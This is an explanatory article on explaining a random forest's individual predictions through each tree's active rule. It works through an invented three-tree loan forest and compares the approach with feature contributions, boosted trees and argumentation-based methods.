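# Explaining a random forest prediction by its active rules and their sensitivity to feature changes

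## Decision trees, random forests and a small worked forest

A random forest is a machine-learning model that predicts by combining the outputs of many decision trees, often a hundred or more. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) gave the method its standard form. The method works on tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each thing recorded about it. A bank might keep a row for every past loan applicant, with columns for income and debt and a final column for whether the bank approved the loan. A learning program builds the forest from those rows, and the forest then predicts the final column for a new applicant.

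Each tree amounts to a set of if-then rules, exactly one of which applies to any given applicant. That rule is the tree's active rule for the applicant. A forest of a hundred trees therefore uses a hundred active rules to make its prediction for one applicant. An explanation of the prediction can start from those rules and from how much the applicant's income or debt would have to change before different rules became active or the prediction changed.

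People want the rules behind a single prediction mostly because the prediction affects someone. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU on a ruling that February, describes a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that such a customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision, and that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Merely handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard. The ruling covers automated decisions in general, but it fairly directly implies that a printout of every tree in a forest would not be enough, while the few rules that apply to one customer might be. People who run a model also have a reason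 to want these rules, since, as Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues point out in *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), it is hard to check whether a forest's predictions are plausible when nobody can follow the paths that lead to them.

### A single tree

A feature is one of the columns a model may use, such as income. An instance is one row, the case that needs a prediction. A split compares one feature with a fixed number, the threshold. Instances with a value at most the threshold go left, and the rest go right. The first split is the root of the tree. Each branch leads either to another split or to a leaf, which gives the tree's output. A root-to-leaf path is the sequence of tests an instance passes through, and a rule is the conditions on one such path together with the leaf's output.

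*Decision Trees*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, shows a small tree for the iris data, a set of flower measurements with three classes. The tree uses only petal width. Flowers with petals at most 0.80 cm wide go to a leaf for class 0. A second split sends the others to class 1 if their petals are at most 1.75 cm wide, and to class 2 if they are wider. The rule for a flower with petals 1.3 cm wide is therefore "if petal width is above 0.80 cm and at most 1.75 cm, predict class 1". The tree has three leaves and so three rules, and no flower can satisfy two of them because it can go only one way at each split.

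Two details of this tree matter for sensitivity. First, the output is constant between thresholds and changes only at them, so petals of 0.9 cm and 1.7 cm get the same class, while petals of 1.75 cm and 1.76 cm get different ones. Second, a value exactly on a threshold goes left. This convention varies between libraries. XGBoost, another popular tree library, sends such a value right, as Khouna, Emine and colleagues note in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026).

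To choose a threshold at each node, the learning program tries the available features and, for each feature, the midpoints between neighbouring values in the training data. It scores each candidate by how cleanly it separates the classes, usually using the Gini impurity. For a group of instances, this is the sum over classes of p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group in that class. Suppose ten past applicants reach a node, five approved and five denied. The impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the maximum for two classes. An income threshold that sends four denied applicants left and the other six right leaves an impurity of 0 on the left and 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.28 on the right. Weighting each side by its size gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17. A debt threshold that leaves a three-to-two mixture on each side scores 0.48. The program takes the income split because its score is lower,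 then repeats the search separately on each side until every leaf holds a single class or a size limit stops it.

So a threshold means less than it may seem to. A tree can cut at an income of 38 simply because the nearest training applicants at that node had incomes of 37 and 39, even if nobody at the bank ever thought 38 important.

The search is also greedy. It takes the best split at each step and never revisits it, so changing a few rows can put a different feature at the first split, which changes everything below it. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data might produce a completely different tree. Mairhöfer and colleagues observe that when a tree is read as an explanation, conclusions about which variables matter may therefore depend on the particular sample and not on a reproducible pattern.

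### From one tree to many

A random forest makes use of this instability. The learning program grows many different trees and combines their outputs, so that some of their individual errors cancel. Breiman used two sources of randomness together to make the trees differ.

A random forest makes its trees differ partly by training each one on its own bootstrap sample, a set of rows drawn at random with replacement from the original data. With 1,000 applicants, each sample consists of 1,000 draws. The chance that a given applicant is never drawn is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 0.37, so each tree misses roughly 37% of the applicants and sees some of the others more than once.

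The other source of randomness is that the program considers only a small random selection of the features at each split. Breiman tried selecting a single feature, and also a larger number that grows slowly with the total number of features, such as five for a dataset with 24. Without this step, a strong feature such as income would probably be chosen for the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would look much alike. With it, income is often missing from the selection, and the program has to find the best split on debt or another feature.

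Breiman gave a mathematical reason for wanting the trees to differ. Let s be the strength of the trees, meaning the average margin by which the share of trees that pick the right class exceeds the share that pick the most popular wrong one. Let ρ be the average correlation between trees in where they go right and wrong. If s is positive, the forest's error rate on new data is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s². For example, if there are two classes and the trees are right 75% of the time on average, s is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3 the bound is 0.9, which is nearly useless, but with a correlation of 0.1 it falls to 0.3. Breiman thought the bound was likely to be loose, but it suggests that a forest works better when its trees are individually decent and their mistakes are as unrelated as possible.

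In Breiman's experiments, forests made far fewer errors than their individual trees. On the German credit data, which has 1,000 cases and 24 input columns, he set aside a random tenth of the rows, built a forest of 100 trees on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. On average, the forests misclassified 24.4% of the held-out cases, and their individual trees misclassified 33.3%. The randomness used to build these trees makes each one less accurate, so a carefully built single tree would probably do somewhat better than 33.3%. On a simulated problem with ten classes and 1,000 weak yes-or-no inputs, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time and the forest 2.8%. In a forest like that, the rule that any one tree applies to an instance is more likely to point to the wrong class than the right one, which is a reason for caution about presenting a single rule as the reason for a prediction.

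Adding trees does not make a forest overfit, that is, learn the quirks of its training data at the expense of new cases. Breiman proved that the error approaches a limit as the number of trees increases. Adding trees mainly increases computing time, so people build big forests. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier* builds 100 trees with no limit on depth, and the number of features it tries at each split is the square root of the total. But as Breiman wrote in 2001, a forest is "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

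### Hard and soft voting

Random forests commonly combine their trees' outputs in one of two ways. Under hard voting, which is Breiman's original definition, each tree votes for one class and the class with the most votes wins. Under soft voting, each tree gives a probability for every class, and the forest picks the class with the highest average. These probabilities come from the trees' leaves. If a bank approved six of the ten training applicants in a leaf, that leaf's approval probability is 0.6. scikit-learn's forests use soft voting, according to its *Ensembles* guide. Khouna and colleagues cover both methods with one formula, which adds up each class's scores from all the trees and picks the class with the highest total. Under hard voting, each tree's score for a class is either 0 or 1.

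Hard and soft voting can disagree. Suppose three trees give an applicant approval probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Under hard voting, the forest approves the loan by two votes to one. Under soft voting, the average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.43, which is below one half, so the forest denies it. Hard voting ignores the size of the majority in each leaf, so a leaf split six to four counts as much as a unanimous one. In an average, one leaf with a large majority can outweigh two with small majorities.

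How often the two schemes disagree depends on how the trees were built. Under scikit-learn's defaults, disagreement should be rare. With no limit on depth, the trees keep splitting until practically every leaf holds one class, so nearly every leaf probability is 0 or 1 and their average is the share of votes. The schemes disagree more often when someone restricts the trees, for instance by requiring at least five training instances in each leaf, a starting value that scikit-learn recommends for single trees. An explanation of a forest's prediction has to follow the scheme the forest uses, because a rule that narrowly wins its tree's vote has full weight under voting but little under averaging.

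Hard voting also needs a rule for ties when the number of trees is even. Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, count a tie as a negative prediction, while scikit-learn's general voting tool picks the tied class that comes first in sorted order. Ties cannot occur with two classes and an odd number of trees.

### The loan forest

The worked examples use an invented forest small enough to check by hand. It has two features, income and debt, each ranging from 0 to 100 in the training data, and two classes, approve and deny. It has three trees and uses hard voting, so two agreeing trees decide the outcome and a tie is impossible. The trees have eight root-to-leaf paths in total.

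| Tree | Conditions on the path | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | income at most 38 | deny |
| A | income above 38, debt at most 35 | approve |
| A | income above 38, debt above 35 | deny |
| B | debt at most 25 | approve |
| B | debt above 25, income at most 60 | deny |
| B | debt above 25, income above 60 | approve |
| C | income at most 45 | deny |
| C | income above 45 | approve |

The trees differ in the way that trees grown from resampled data and random feature selections do. Tree A splits on income first, Tree B splits on debt first, and Tree C does not use debt. The income threshold is 38 in one tree, 45 in another and 60 in the third. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, Trees A and C predict denial and Tree B predicts approval because the debt is low, so the forest predicts denial by two votes to one.

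We will explain the forest's predictions for two applicants. Applicant X has an income of 48 and a debt of 20. Applicant Y has an income of 70 and a debt of 27.

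## What an active rule is and how to list them

An active rule is a rule whose conditions the instance satisfies, and each tree has exactly one active rule per instance. The loan forest has the same eight rules for every applicant, and an applicant's income and debt determine which three are active.

### The listing procedure

To list the active rules, a program does the following for each tree:

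1. It sends the instance down from the root, one test at a time, until it reaches a leaf.
2. It records which leaf this is and what the leaf's output is.
3. It collects the conditions on the path, with "at most" for every left turn and "above" for every right turn.
4. It merges repeated tests of the same feature into one interval.

Applicant X has an income of 48 and a debt of 20. In Tree A, X goes right because 48 is above 38, then left because 20 is at most 35, and reaches a leaf that approves. Tree A's active rule for X is "income above 38 and debt at most 35, approve". In Tree B, X reaches a leaf after a single test, debt at most 25, so the active rule is "debt at most 25, approve" and doesn't involve income. In Tree C, 48 is above 45, so the active rule is "income above 45, approve".

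The merging step matters for deeper trees, which often test a feature several times on one path. Suppose a path contains "income above 20", "income at most 80", "income above 38" and "income at most 60". The last two conditions imply the first two, so all four reduce to an income above 38 and at most 60.

Popolin Neto and Paulovich turned this into a general formula for ExMatrix, a method for displaying a forest's rules as a matrix that they introduced in *Explainable Matrix* (2020). Popolin Neto (2022), in *Random Forest interpretability*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, gives it as follows. For a feature that the path tests:

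- The lower limit is the largest θ among the path's tests of the form "feature > θ". If there is no such test, it is the smallest value of the feature in the data.
- The upper limit is the smallest θ among the path's tests of the form "feature ≤ θ". If there is no such test, it is the largest value of the feature in the data.

A feature that the path never tests gets no interval. The largest "above" threshold is normally also the last one on the path, because the learning program only tries thresholds between the values of the training instances still at the node. A program can therefore overwrite the old limit each time it reaches a new test on the same side.

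The intervals of one rule mark out a region of feature values, the rule box. For the loan forest, where both features run from 0 to 100 in the training data, X and Y have these active rules:

| Tree | Applicant | Income | Debt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 38 to 100 | 0 to 35 | approve |
| B | X | not tested | 0 to 25 | approve |
| B | Y | 60 to 100 | 25 to 100 | approve |
| C | X and Y | 45 to 100 | not tested | approve |

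Each applicant has 3 active rules out of the forest's 8, and the forest approves both by three votes to none. The two lists differ only in Tree B, which approves X for having little debt. Y's debt of 27 is slightly too high for that rule, so Tree B approves Y for having an income above 60. An active rule can contain conditions that the forest's prediction does not need, so the list shows how the forest reached its prediction, but not that every item on it was necessary.

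### Coverage and certainty

A rule's conditions don't show how much training data supports it, so ExMatrix attaches two measures to each rule. Certainty is the set of class proportions among the training instances in the rule's leaf, and the class with the highest proportion is the rule's output. Coverage is the share of that class's training instances for which the rule holds.

Popolin Neto's example uses a forest of three trees that classifies iris flowers. One rule assigns the species versicolor to flowers with sepals longer than 6.15 cm and petals more than 0.75 cm and at most 1.75 cm wide. It holds for 10 of the 35 versicolor flowers in the training data, so its coverage is 10/35, or about 0.29. Its leaf is 83% versicolor and 17% virginica, which fits 10 versicolor flowers and 2 virginica flowers. The thesis at one point mistakenly describes the 83% as the share of versicolor flowers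 for which the rule is valid, but that share is the coverage of 0.29.

So the rule is right about most of the flowers it applies to, but most versicolor flowers satisfy some other rule in the same tree. High certainty with low coverage is common in deep trees. A leaf with a single approved applicant has a certainty of 100%, but if the training data has 500 approved applicants, its coverage is only 0.2%. Under scikit-learn's default settings, nearly every leaf is pure, so almost every rule has a certainty close to 100% and only coverage helps to distinguish a broad rule from one that fits a single training case.

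With bootstrap sampling, a rule's class proportions and coverage can come from slightly different sets of rows. The class proportions stored in a tree's leaf come from that tree's own bootstrap sample, while coverage as defined above counts rows in the original training data. PyPI's *ExMatrix Method*, the page for the method's Python package, avoids this mismatch in its iris example by turning bootstrap sampling off. When bootstrap sampling is on, it helps to state which rows each figure uses.

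An explanation of the forest's actual prediction should use the output that the tree stored for each active rule. In a small leaf, the majority class in the tree's bootstrap sample, which the forest uses, may differ from the majority in the full dataset. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) instead assigns each extracted rule the most common class among the dataset rows that satisfy it, which is reasonable for its aim of finding a set of rules that roughly mimics the forest.

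### Cost, and how scikit-learn exposes the paths

Listing the active rules takes much less computation than extracting all the rules. Takemura and Inoue show that K trees with at most h tests on any path (height h) contain at most K × 2^h rules, which is 102,400 for 100 trees of height 10. An instance follows only one path per tree, so finding its 100 active rules takes at most 100 × 10 = 1,000 comparisons. The forest already makes these comparisons when it predicts, so listing the rules adds almost no computation.

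Adding each rule's coverage takes more computation, since a program has to check the rule against the training data. With 1,000 training rows, checking the 100 active rules takes at most 100 × 1,000 × 10, or a million comparisons, which a computer does almost instantly. Checking all 102,400 rules takes up to about a billion comparisons. In practice, forests have fewer rules than this upper limit. Popolin Neto trained a forest of 128 trees without a depth limit on 70% of a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients, and it had 3,278 rules, about 26 per tree. The 128 active rules for one patient are about 4% of the forest's rules.

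In scikit-learn, `apply` returns the number of the leaf that an instance reaches, and `decision_path` returns all the nodes it passes through. The tree stores the feature, threshold, and left and right child of every node in parallel arrays. scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* uses these to print the conditions for one iris flower in a tree with five nodes, three of them leaves. The flower's petal width of 2.4 cm is above 0.80 and its petal length of 5.1 cm is above 4.95, so it lands in the leaf numbered 4, where 97.4% of the training flowers belong to class 2. The training data contain 41 flowers of that class, and the proportions imply that 38 of them are in this leaf along with one flower of class 1. The active rule therefore has a certainty of 97.4% and a coverage of 38/41, or about 93%.

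Forests have the same two functions. In the copy of scikit-learn's source code on GitVerse, the forest's `apply` returns one leaf number per tree, which is the most compact way to list the active rules. Node numbers restart from zero in each tree, so leaf 4 in one tree is unrelated to leaf 4 in the next. The forest's `decision_path` returns a table with a column for every node in every tree, and an array that marks where each tree's columns begin. To get coverage, a program can run the training data through `apply` once and count, for each tree, how many rows of the relevant class land in the same leaf as the instance.

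The conditions of an active rule should all come from the same path. Takemura and Inoue point out that building new rules from pooled split conditions could produce combinations that exist in none of the trees. For example, "income above 60 and debt at most 35" isn't a rule of the loan forest, even though Y satisfies it and it looks like a natural summary of Trees A and B.

### Hard cases for the definition

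When an applicant's income is exactly 45, Tree C's threshold, the rule "income at most 45" holds and "income above 45" does not, so Tree C denies the applicant and has exactly one active rule. Each interval therefore has to exclude its lower threshold and include its upper one. If intervals included both, an income of 45 would satisfy two rules of the same tree. ExMatrix writes an interval as a pair of numbers, such as 0.75 and 1.75, without marking which end is included, so a program that uses these pairs has to keep the convention separately. For XGBoost's trees, each interval has to include its lower threshold and exclude its upper one.

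Rounding can also move a value across a threshold. scikit-learn converts feature values to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Just above 16.8 million, this format can represent only even whole numbers. If a tree splits a loan amount at 20,000,000, a request for 20,000,001 becomes 20,000,000 inside the tree and goes left. A program that compares the original amount with the threshold will still print "above 20,000,000", so the reported leaf is correct but the printed condition is wrong. Working out each condition from which child comes next on the recorded path is safer than repeating the comparison.

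Values outside the training range cause trouble for a different reason. Suppose an applicant has an income of 500, when nobody in the training data had more than 100. Tree C still sends the applicant right, so "income above 45, approve" is the active rule. But the ExMatrix interval for that rule is 45 to 100, with the training maximum filled in as the upper limit, so a program that checked 500 against it would find no active rule in Tree C. The iris rule above has the same problem, since its sepal length interval ends at 7.9 cm only because no flower in the data had longer sepals. The filled-in limits are useful for drawing a rule to scale, but a program that tests whether a rule holds should treat the missing side as infinite. It should probably also warn the reader when a value is outside the training range, because trees are not good at extrapolation, according to scikit-learn's documentation.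 The rule alone doesn't show that an income of 500 is unusual, since an income of 46 activates the same rule.

Missing values fit the definition less well. When scikit-learn grows a tree on data with missing values, it tries each threshold with those values going left and then right, and keeps the better split. At prediction time, a missing value goes in the direction chosen in training. If the feature had no missing values in training, a missing value goes to the child that received more training instances. Either way, the instance reaches one leaf per tree, so each tree still has one active rule, but the instance may not satisfy that rule's conditions in any ordinary sense. Suppose income had no missing values in training, most training applicants at Tree C's root had incomes above 45, and a new applicant leaves the income field blank. Tree C approves the applicant, but printing "income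 above 45" as the reason would misstate the applicant's data. The program should print something like "income missing, treated as above 45".

A split can also separate missing values from all known values. The source code of scikit-learn (2026) sets the threshold to infinity when every known value goes left and the missing ones go right. The condition "income at most infinity" then means that the applicant's income is known.

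In an issue on scikit-learn's GitHub page, a user argued that sending unexpected missing values to the larger child biases predictions towards the bigger class when there are 1,000 training samples of one class and 10 of the other. The user proposed sending these values left or right at random, with probability proportional to the size of each child. This might well reduce the bias, but the same applicant could then have different active rules on two runs, and an explanation would have to record which way each value was sent.

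A condition with "at most" makes no sense for a categorical feature such as occupation unless someone first turns the categories into numbers. Users of scikit-learn's forests have had to do this by hand. In the German credit data that Popolin Neto used, the length of an applicant's current employment is a code, and 2 stands for less than a year. A customer would need a translation to understand a condition such as "employment code at most 2.5". scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the change list for a release still in development in November, describes new splits that work on categories directly, for forests with two classes and up to 255 categories per feature.

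A split of this kind sends one set of categories left and the rest right. The interval formulas don't apply to it, so the merging step instead keeps the categories that pass every test on the path. If one test admits sales, teaching and farming, and a later one excludes farming and mining, the merged condition is "occupation is sales or teaching". Takemura and Inoue likewise replace the threshold with membership of a subset, and *RuleExplorer* (2024) extends the matrix display to categorical features, which earlier displays of this kind did not handle. The rule box then has an interval for each numerical feature and a set of permitted values for each categorical one.

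### Active rules and feature contributions

Another common way to explain a single prediction is to score each feature. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) computes these scores from the same paths that yield the active rules. At each node on a path, some share of the training instances belongs to a given class. When the instance being explained moves from a node to its child, this share changes, and the method credits the change to the feature tested at the parent node. A feature's contribution is the sum of its changes along each path, averaged over all trees.

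Palczewska and colleagues work through an example with ten iris flowers, five versicolor and five virginica, and two trees. The first flower has petals 4.5 cm long. In the first tree, the virginica share starts at 3/7 and drops to 0 after one test of petal length. In the second tree, it starts at 4/7, falls by 9/28 after a test of petal length, rises by 1/4 after a test of sepal width, and falls by 1/2 to 0 after a second test of petal length. So petal length contributes (−3/7 − 9/28 − 1/2)/2 = −0.625 and sepal width contributes (1/4)/2 = 0.125. The average starting share is 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.625 = 0, which matches the forest's unanimous prediction of versicolor. Under hard voting, they note, the average starting share plus the contributions equals the share of votes only if every leaf holds a single class. Under soft voting, the sum equals the forest's prediction even with impure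 leaves, because the forest averages the leaf proportions.

These scores show the direction and rough size of each feature's effect on the prediction, but they contain no thresholds. Three of the versicolor flowers in the example have petals 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 cm long, yet all three get the same scores, −0.375 for petal length and −0.125 for sepal width. The scores don't show which of the three is closest to a petal length at which a tree would change its output.

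Contributions can also cancel. One virginica flower with petals 5.2 cm long gets a score of zero for every feature, and the forest is tied, with one tree predicting each class. Both trees test petal length, but 5.2 cm is short enough to count as versicolor in one and long enough to count as virginica in the other. The zero scores don't show that petal length mattered, but a list of the two active rules would, along with both thresholds.

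Contribution scores have an advantage over the list of active rules in a large forest, because there is one score per feature however many trees there are, while the list gets longer with every tree. But working out how much an applicant's income or debt would have to change requires the thresholds, which the scores don't include.

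## Why several rules are active at once and how they are combined

A forest has one active rule per tree because each tree sorts every possible applicant into exactly one leaf. The first split divides the feature space into two parts with no overlap or gap, and each later split does the same to one of the existing parts. So however large the tree grows, its rule boxes cover the whole space without overlapping. In the loan forest, the feature space is a 100 by 100 square with an area of 10,000. Tree A's three boxes have areas of 3,800, 2,170 and 4,030, which add up to 10,000. The box areas in Tree B and in Tree C each have the same total.

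The learning program grows each tree without regard to the others, so the boxes of different trees can overlap. The loan forest's eight boxes have a total area of 30,000, so they cover the square three times and every applicant is in three of them. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes the rules of a single tree as "exhaustive and exclusive". The rules of a whole forest are exhaustive but not exclusive.

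Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call the overlap between two rules positive if both can apply to the same input and have the same output, and negative if their outputs differ. Two boxes overlap if their intervals overlap for every feature. The loan forest has 21 pairs of rules from different trees. Ten pairs overlap positively, seven overlap negatively, and four can never be active together, such as "income at most 38, deny" in Tree A and "income above 45, approve" in Tree C. Siala and colleagues also point out that the intervals of two rules can overlap even when no real input satisfies both, for example if one rule requires an applicant to be unemployed and the other requires a salary above 50,000.

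### Single trees, rule lists and boosted trees

A single tree needs no method for combining rules, because only one rule applies to each input. An ordered rule list doesn't need one either, because the program applies only the first rule that matches, even if several do. Written as a list, tree B is "if debt is at most 25, approve; otherwise, if income is at most 60, deny; otherwise, approve". Applicant X, with an income of 48 and a debt of 20, satisfies the conditions in both the first and second rules, but the program applies the first and approves.

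The second line can't be read on its own because it covers only people who failed the first. As Krishnamoorthy (2026) points out in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, the meaning of any rule in an ordered list depends on all the earlier ones having failed. An active rule from a tree, by contrast, contains all its own conditions.

In an ordered rule list, a single rule gives both the explanation and the probability. *RCProb* (2026), which presents a method for extracting such lists from forests, also tried pooling all the rules that match an instance. This improved the probabilities of an older extraction method, RC+, but the resulting probability no longer came from a single rule. The same is always true of a forest's probability.

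Like random forests, boosted trees such as XGBoost's have one active rule per tree, but the model adds the leaves' scores instead of counting votes. Training builds the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For two classes, the model adds the active leaves' scores to a constant starting score and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, if the starting score is 0 and an applicant's three active leaves have scores of +1.5, −0.4 and −0.4, the total is 0.7 and the probability of approval is about 0.67. The model therefore predicts approval, whereas a majority vote would reject the applicant because two of the three leaves have negative scores.

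Each tree in a boosted model corrects the trees before it, so a score of −0.4 is not necessarily a vote to deny. It may only mean that the first tree's +1.5 was somewhat too high for applicants in that leaf. A forest's rule, by contrast, keeps its meaning when someone removes or reorders the other trees.

Boosted models also tend to use the same feature repeatedly. Krishnamoorthy gives the example of a heart-risk model in which one measurement might appear in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds. Krishnamoorthy's alternative allows each feature in at most one tree and re-estimates all the leaf scores together at the end. Active rules from different trees therefore never set competing thresholds for the same feature, though they can still push the prediction in opposite directions. On twelve clinical datasets, a reviewer would have 9 to 87 times fewer items to read than with XGBoost.

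### The common box

The common box is the overlap of all the active rules' boxes. For each feature, its lower limit is the highest of the rules' lower limits, and its upper limit is the lowest of their upper limits. For X, Tree A requires an income above 38 and Tree C an income above 45, so the lower limit is 45. Tree A requires a debt of at most 35 and Tree B a debt of at most 25, so the upper limit is 25. X's common box is therefore "income above 45 and debt at most 25". The thresholds 38 and 35 are redundant because anyone who meets the tighter limits also meets them. Y's common box is "income above 60 and debt above 25 and at most 35".

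The common box always contains the applicant. Each tree applies a single rule throughout the box, and at any point outside it, at least one tree applies a different rule.

Potyka and colleagues divide the inputs more finely, cutting each feature at every threshold that occurs anywhere in the forest. All inputs in the same cell then have the same active rules. The loan forest has four income intervals and three debt intervals, which make 12 cells. X's cell ends at an income of 60 because 60 is a threshold in Tree B. But Tree B tests income only when debt is above 25, so X's common box does not end there, and an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 20 has the same three active rules as X. The 12 cells merge into 10 common boxes. The three trees agree in four of these boxes, and in the other six at least one active rule contradicts the forest's prediction.

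Adding a tree can shrink the common box but never enlarge it. In a forest of several hundred deep trees, most features probably have a threshold close to the applicant's value on each side, so the box becomes very small. An applicant can leave the box without changing the prediction. For example, if X's debt rises from 20 to 30, Tree B switches to a rule that denies, but the forest still approves.

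### Rules that contradict each other

Applicant Z has an income of 48 and a debt of 30. Tree A's active rule for Z is "if income is above 38 and debt is at most 35, approve". Tree B's is "if debt is above 25 and income is at most 60, deny". Tree C's is "if income is above 45, approve". The forest approves Z by two votes to one.

Z meets the conditions of all these rules, but their outputs are incompatible. The contradiction disappears if each rule is a claim about a group of past applicants. If each were a claim about what the bank will do with everyone who meets its conditions, Z would be a counterexample to Tree B's rule. Suppose 40 of the 50 past applicants with incomes above 45 got their loans, and 21 of the 30 with debts above 25 and incomes of at most 60 did not. Both statements can be true, and Z belongs to both groups. These figures don't show which group is the better guide to Z's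 case. The forest combines the outputs by a vote, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't follow from the rules.

People who study rule sets mostly count such conflicts as a fault. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that less overlap is generally preferred because heavy overlap may indicate redundant or conflicting logic. Siala and colleagues treat negative overlap as the most worrying defect a rule set can have, and they found that well-known toolkits learn rule sets with it. With negative overlap, a person can't treat a rule that applies as a guarantee of the prediction, because another rule may also apply and override it.

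A random forest is useful only if its active rules sometimes conflict, although avoiding conflict is a reasonable standard for a rule set meant to be read one rule at a time. If the active rules never conflicted, every tree would make the same prediction for every applicant, and one tree would do as well as a hundred. Breiman's error bound also falls as the trees' mistakes become less correlated, so some disagreement helps. This conflict between rules, called negative overlap, makes the forest harder to read but helps make it accurate.

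Potyka and colleagues started from the conflict and represented the forest as a network of arguments in three layers. The bottom layer has an argument for each interval of each feature, such as "income is above 45 and at most 60". The middle layer has one for each rule, and the top layer has one for each class. An interval attacks the other intervals of the same feature and every rule whose conditions it contradicts. A rule supports the class it predicts and attacks the other classes. A class wins if its accepted supporters outnumber its accepted attackers.

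The loan forest gives seven interval arguments, eight rule arguments and two class arguments. For Z, the accepted intervals are incomes from 45 to 60 and debts from 25 to 35. These intervals eliminate five of the eight rules, leaving three active. Two of the active rules support "approve" and attack "deny", and the third does the reverse, so "approve" wins.

Potyka and colleagues proved that the network's stable outcomes match the forest's predictions except when the vote is tied. This holds for two classes, but with three or more, their definitions seem to require the winner to have over half the votes. If three classes get four, three and three votes, the forest picks the class with four, but in the network that class has four supporters and six attackers, so it loses.

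### Does the list explain the prediction?

There is a simple argument that a list of active rules is a complete explanation:

1. A tree's output for an applicant depends only on its active rule.
2. The forest's prediction depends only on the trees' outputs.
3. The list of active rules therefore fixes the prediction.
4. Whatever fixes a prediction explains it.

A single tree's active rule determines its output exactly, because the output is part of the rule. The list of active rules also determines the forest's prediction exactly, as long as it records what the forest combines. This is each rule's class under hard voting, or each leaf's class probabilities under soft voting. For a boosted model, the list needs the leaf scores and the starting score.

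So the list determines the prediction, and anyone who has it can recompute the result by hand. Some popular methods don't offer this. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the forest's behaviour around one instance. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that such an explanation comes with no guarantee, because the simple model is only an approximation.

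The last step is weak because it assumes that whatever fixes a prediction explains it. Z's application form and a printout of the whole forest together fix the prediction, but hardly anyone would call them an explanation. Reproducing a prediction isn't enough either. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods that replace a forest with something simpler, and warns that a close imitation of the forest's predictions may rely on different variables and so mislead. The list of active rules avoids this problem because it comes from the forest itself, but calling it an explanation still requires some reason other than that it fixes the prediction.

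The most common complaint about listing every active rule is length. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, writes that people find it very hard to grasp an explanation made of several hundred paths, often with conflicting predictions. With 100 trees and ten conditions per path, the list has 1,000 conditions. The common box partly solves this because it has at most two limits per feature however many trees there are, or at most 48 numbers for 24 numerical features. But it leaves out the rules' outputs, and in a big forest it may be so narrow that it covers almost no one but the applicant. Keeping only some of the rules also shortens the list, but the remaining rules no longer guarantee the prediction unless they are selected to do so.

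A related complaint is that much of the list may be irrelevant. Audemard and colleagues define the direct reason for a prediction as all the conditions from the active paths of the trees that voted for it. In their example, three trees use four yes-or-no features to decide whether an orchid belongs to the genus *Cattleya*. The direct reason for rejecting one orchid has three conditions, about its leaves, the size of its flowers and its way of growing, but the way of growing alone guarantees the rejection. In general, the direct reason can contain arbitrarily many more features than a minimal set that guarantees the prediction.

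It seems best to keep dissenting rules in the explanation and label them as dissent. A reader needs them to see how close the decision was and, under soft voting, to compute the average. It is odd, though, to offer "debt above 25 and income at most 60, deny" as part of the reason Z got a loan, and the direct reason drops it. The direct reason keeps "income above 45 and debt at most 35", which still guarantees approval under hard voting because Trees A and C outvote Tree B anywhere in that region. But it doesn't show that Z's approval was two to one and X's was unanimous.

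The list also doesn't show which past applicants the rules came from, though coverage and certainty help a little. Boström describes a complete answer for forests that average their leaves' class proportions. In these forests, the probability for a class is exactly a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example's weight is its share of the active leaf in each tree, averaged over all the trees. Suppose a past applicant makes up a quarter of Z's active leaf in Tree A, half in Tree B and none in Tree C. That person's weight is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.25, so their outcome accounts for a quarter of the prediction.

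But this answer makes the length problem worse. In Boström's experiment on 4,200 chemical compounds with two classes, a forest of 100 trees used about 566 training compounds per prediction on average. A forest of 1,500 trees used about 2,050, and accuracy rose only from 78.9% to 79.1%. Boström therefore proposed predicting from only the highest-weighted examples. This kept or improved performance, but the result is a different model.

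### How much of the list survives retraining

If the bank retrains the forest on the same data with only the random seed changed, the trees will be different. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) calls this variation a matter of reproducibility and distinguishes it from convergence, which is how much the predictions change when the forest gets more trees.

A forest's prediction usually stays the same when the random seed changes. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that predictions are stable across seeds if their variance across seeds is small enough. In a forest, that variance is inversely proportional to the number of trees. Suppose that a newly grown tree has a 70% chance of approving a certain applicant. In forests of 100 trees, the share of approving trees then has a standard deviation of about 4.6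 percentage points between seeds. A denial would require a share more than four standard deviations below average, so practically every seed gives an approval. If the chance is only 52%, roughly one seed in three gives a denial, and with 1,000 trees, about one in ten still does. *optRF* found in real datasets that stability rises with more trees, but by smaller and smaller amounts, while computing time grows in proportion to the number of trees.

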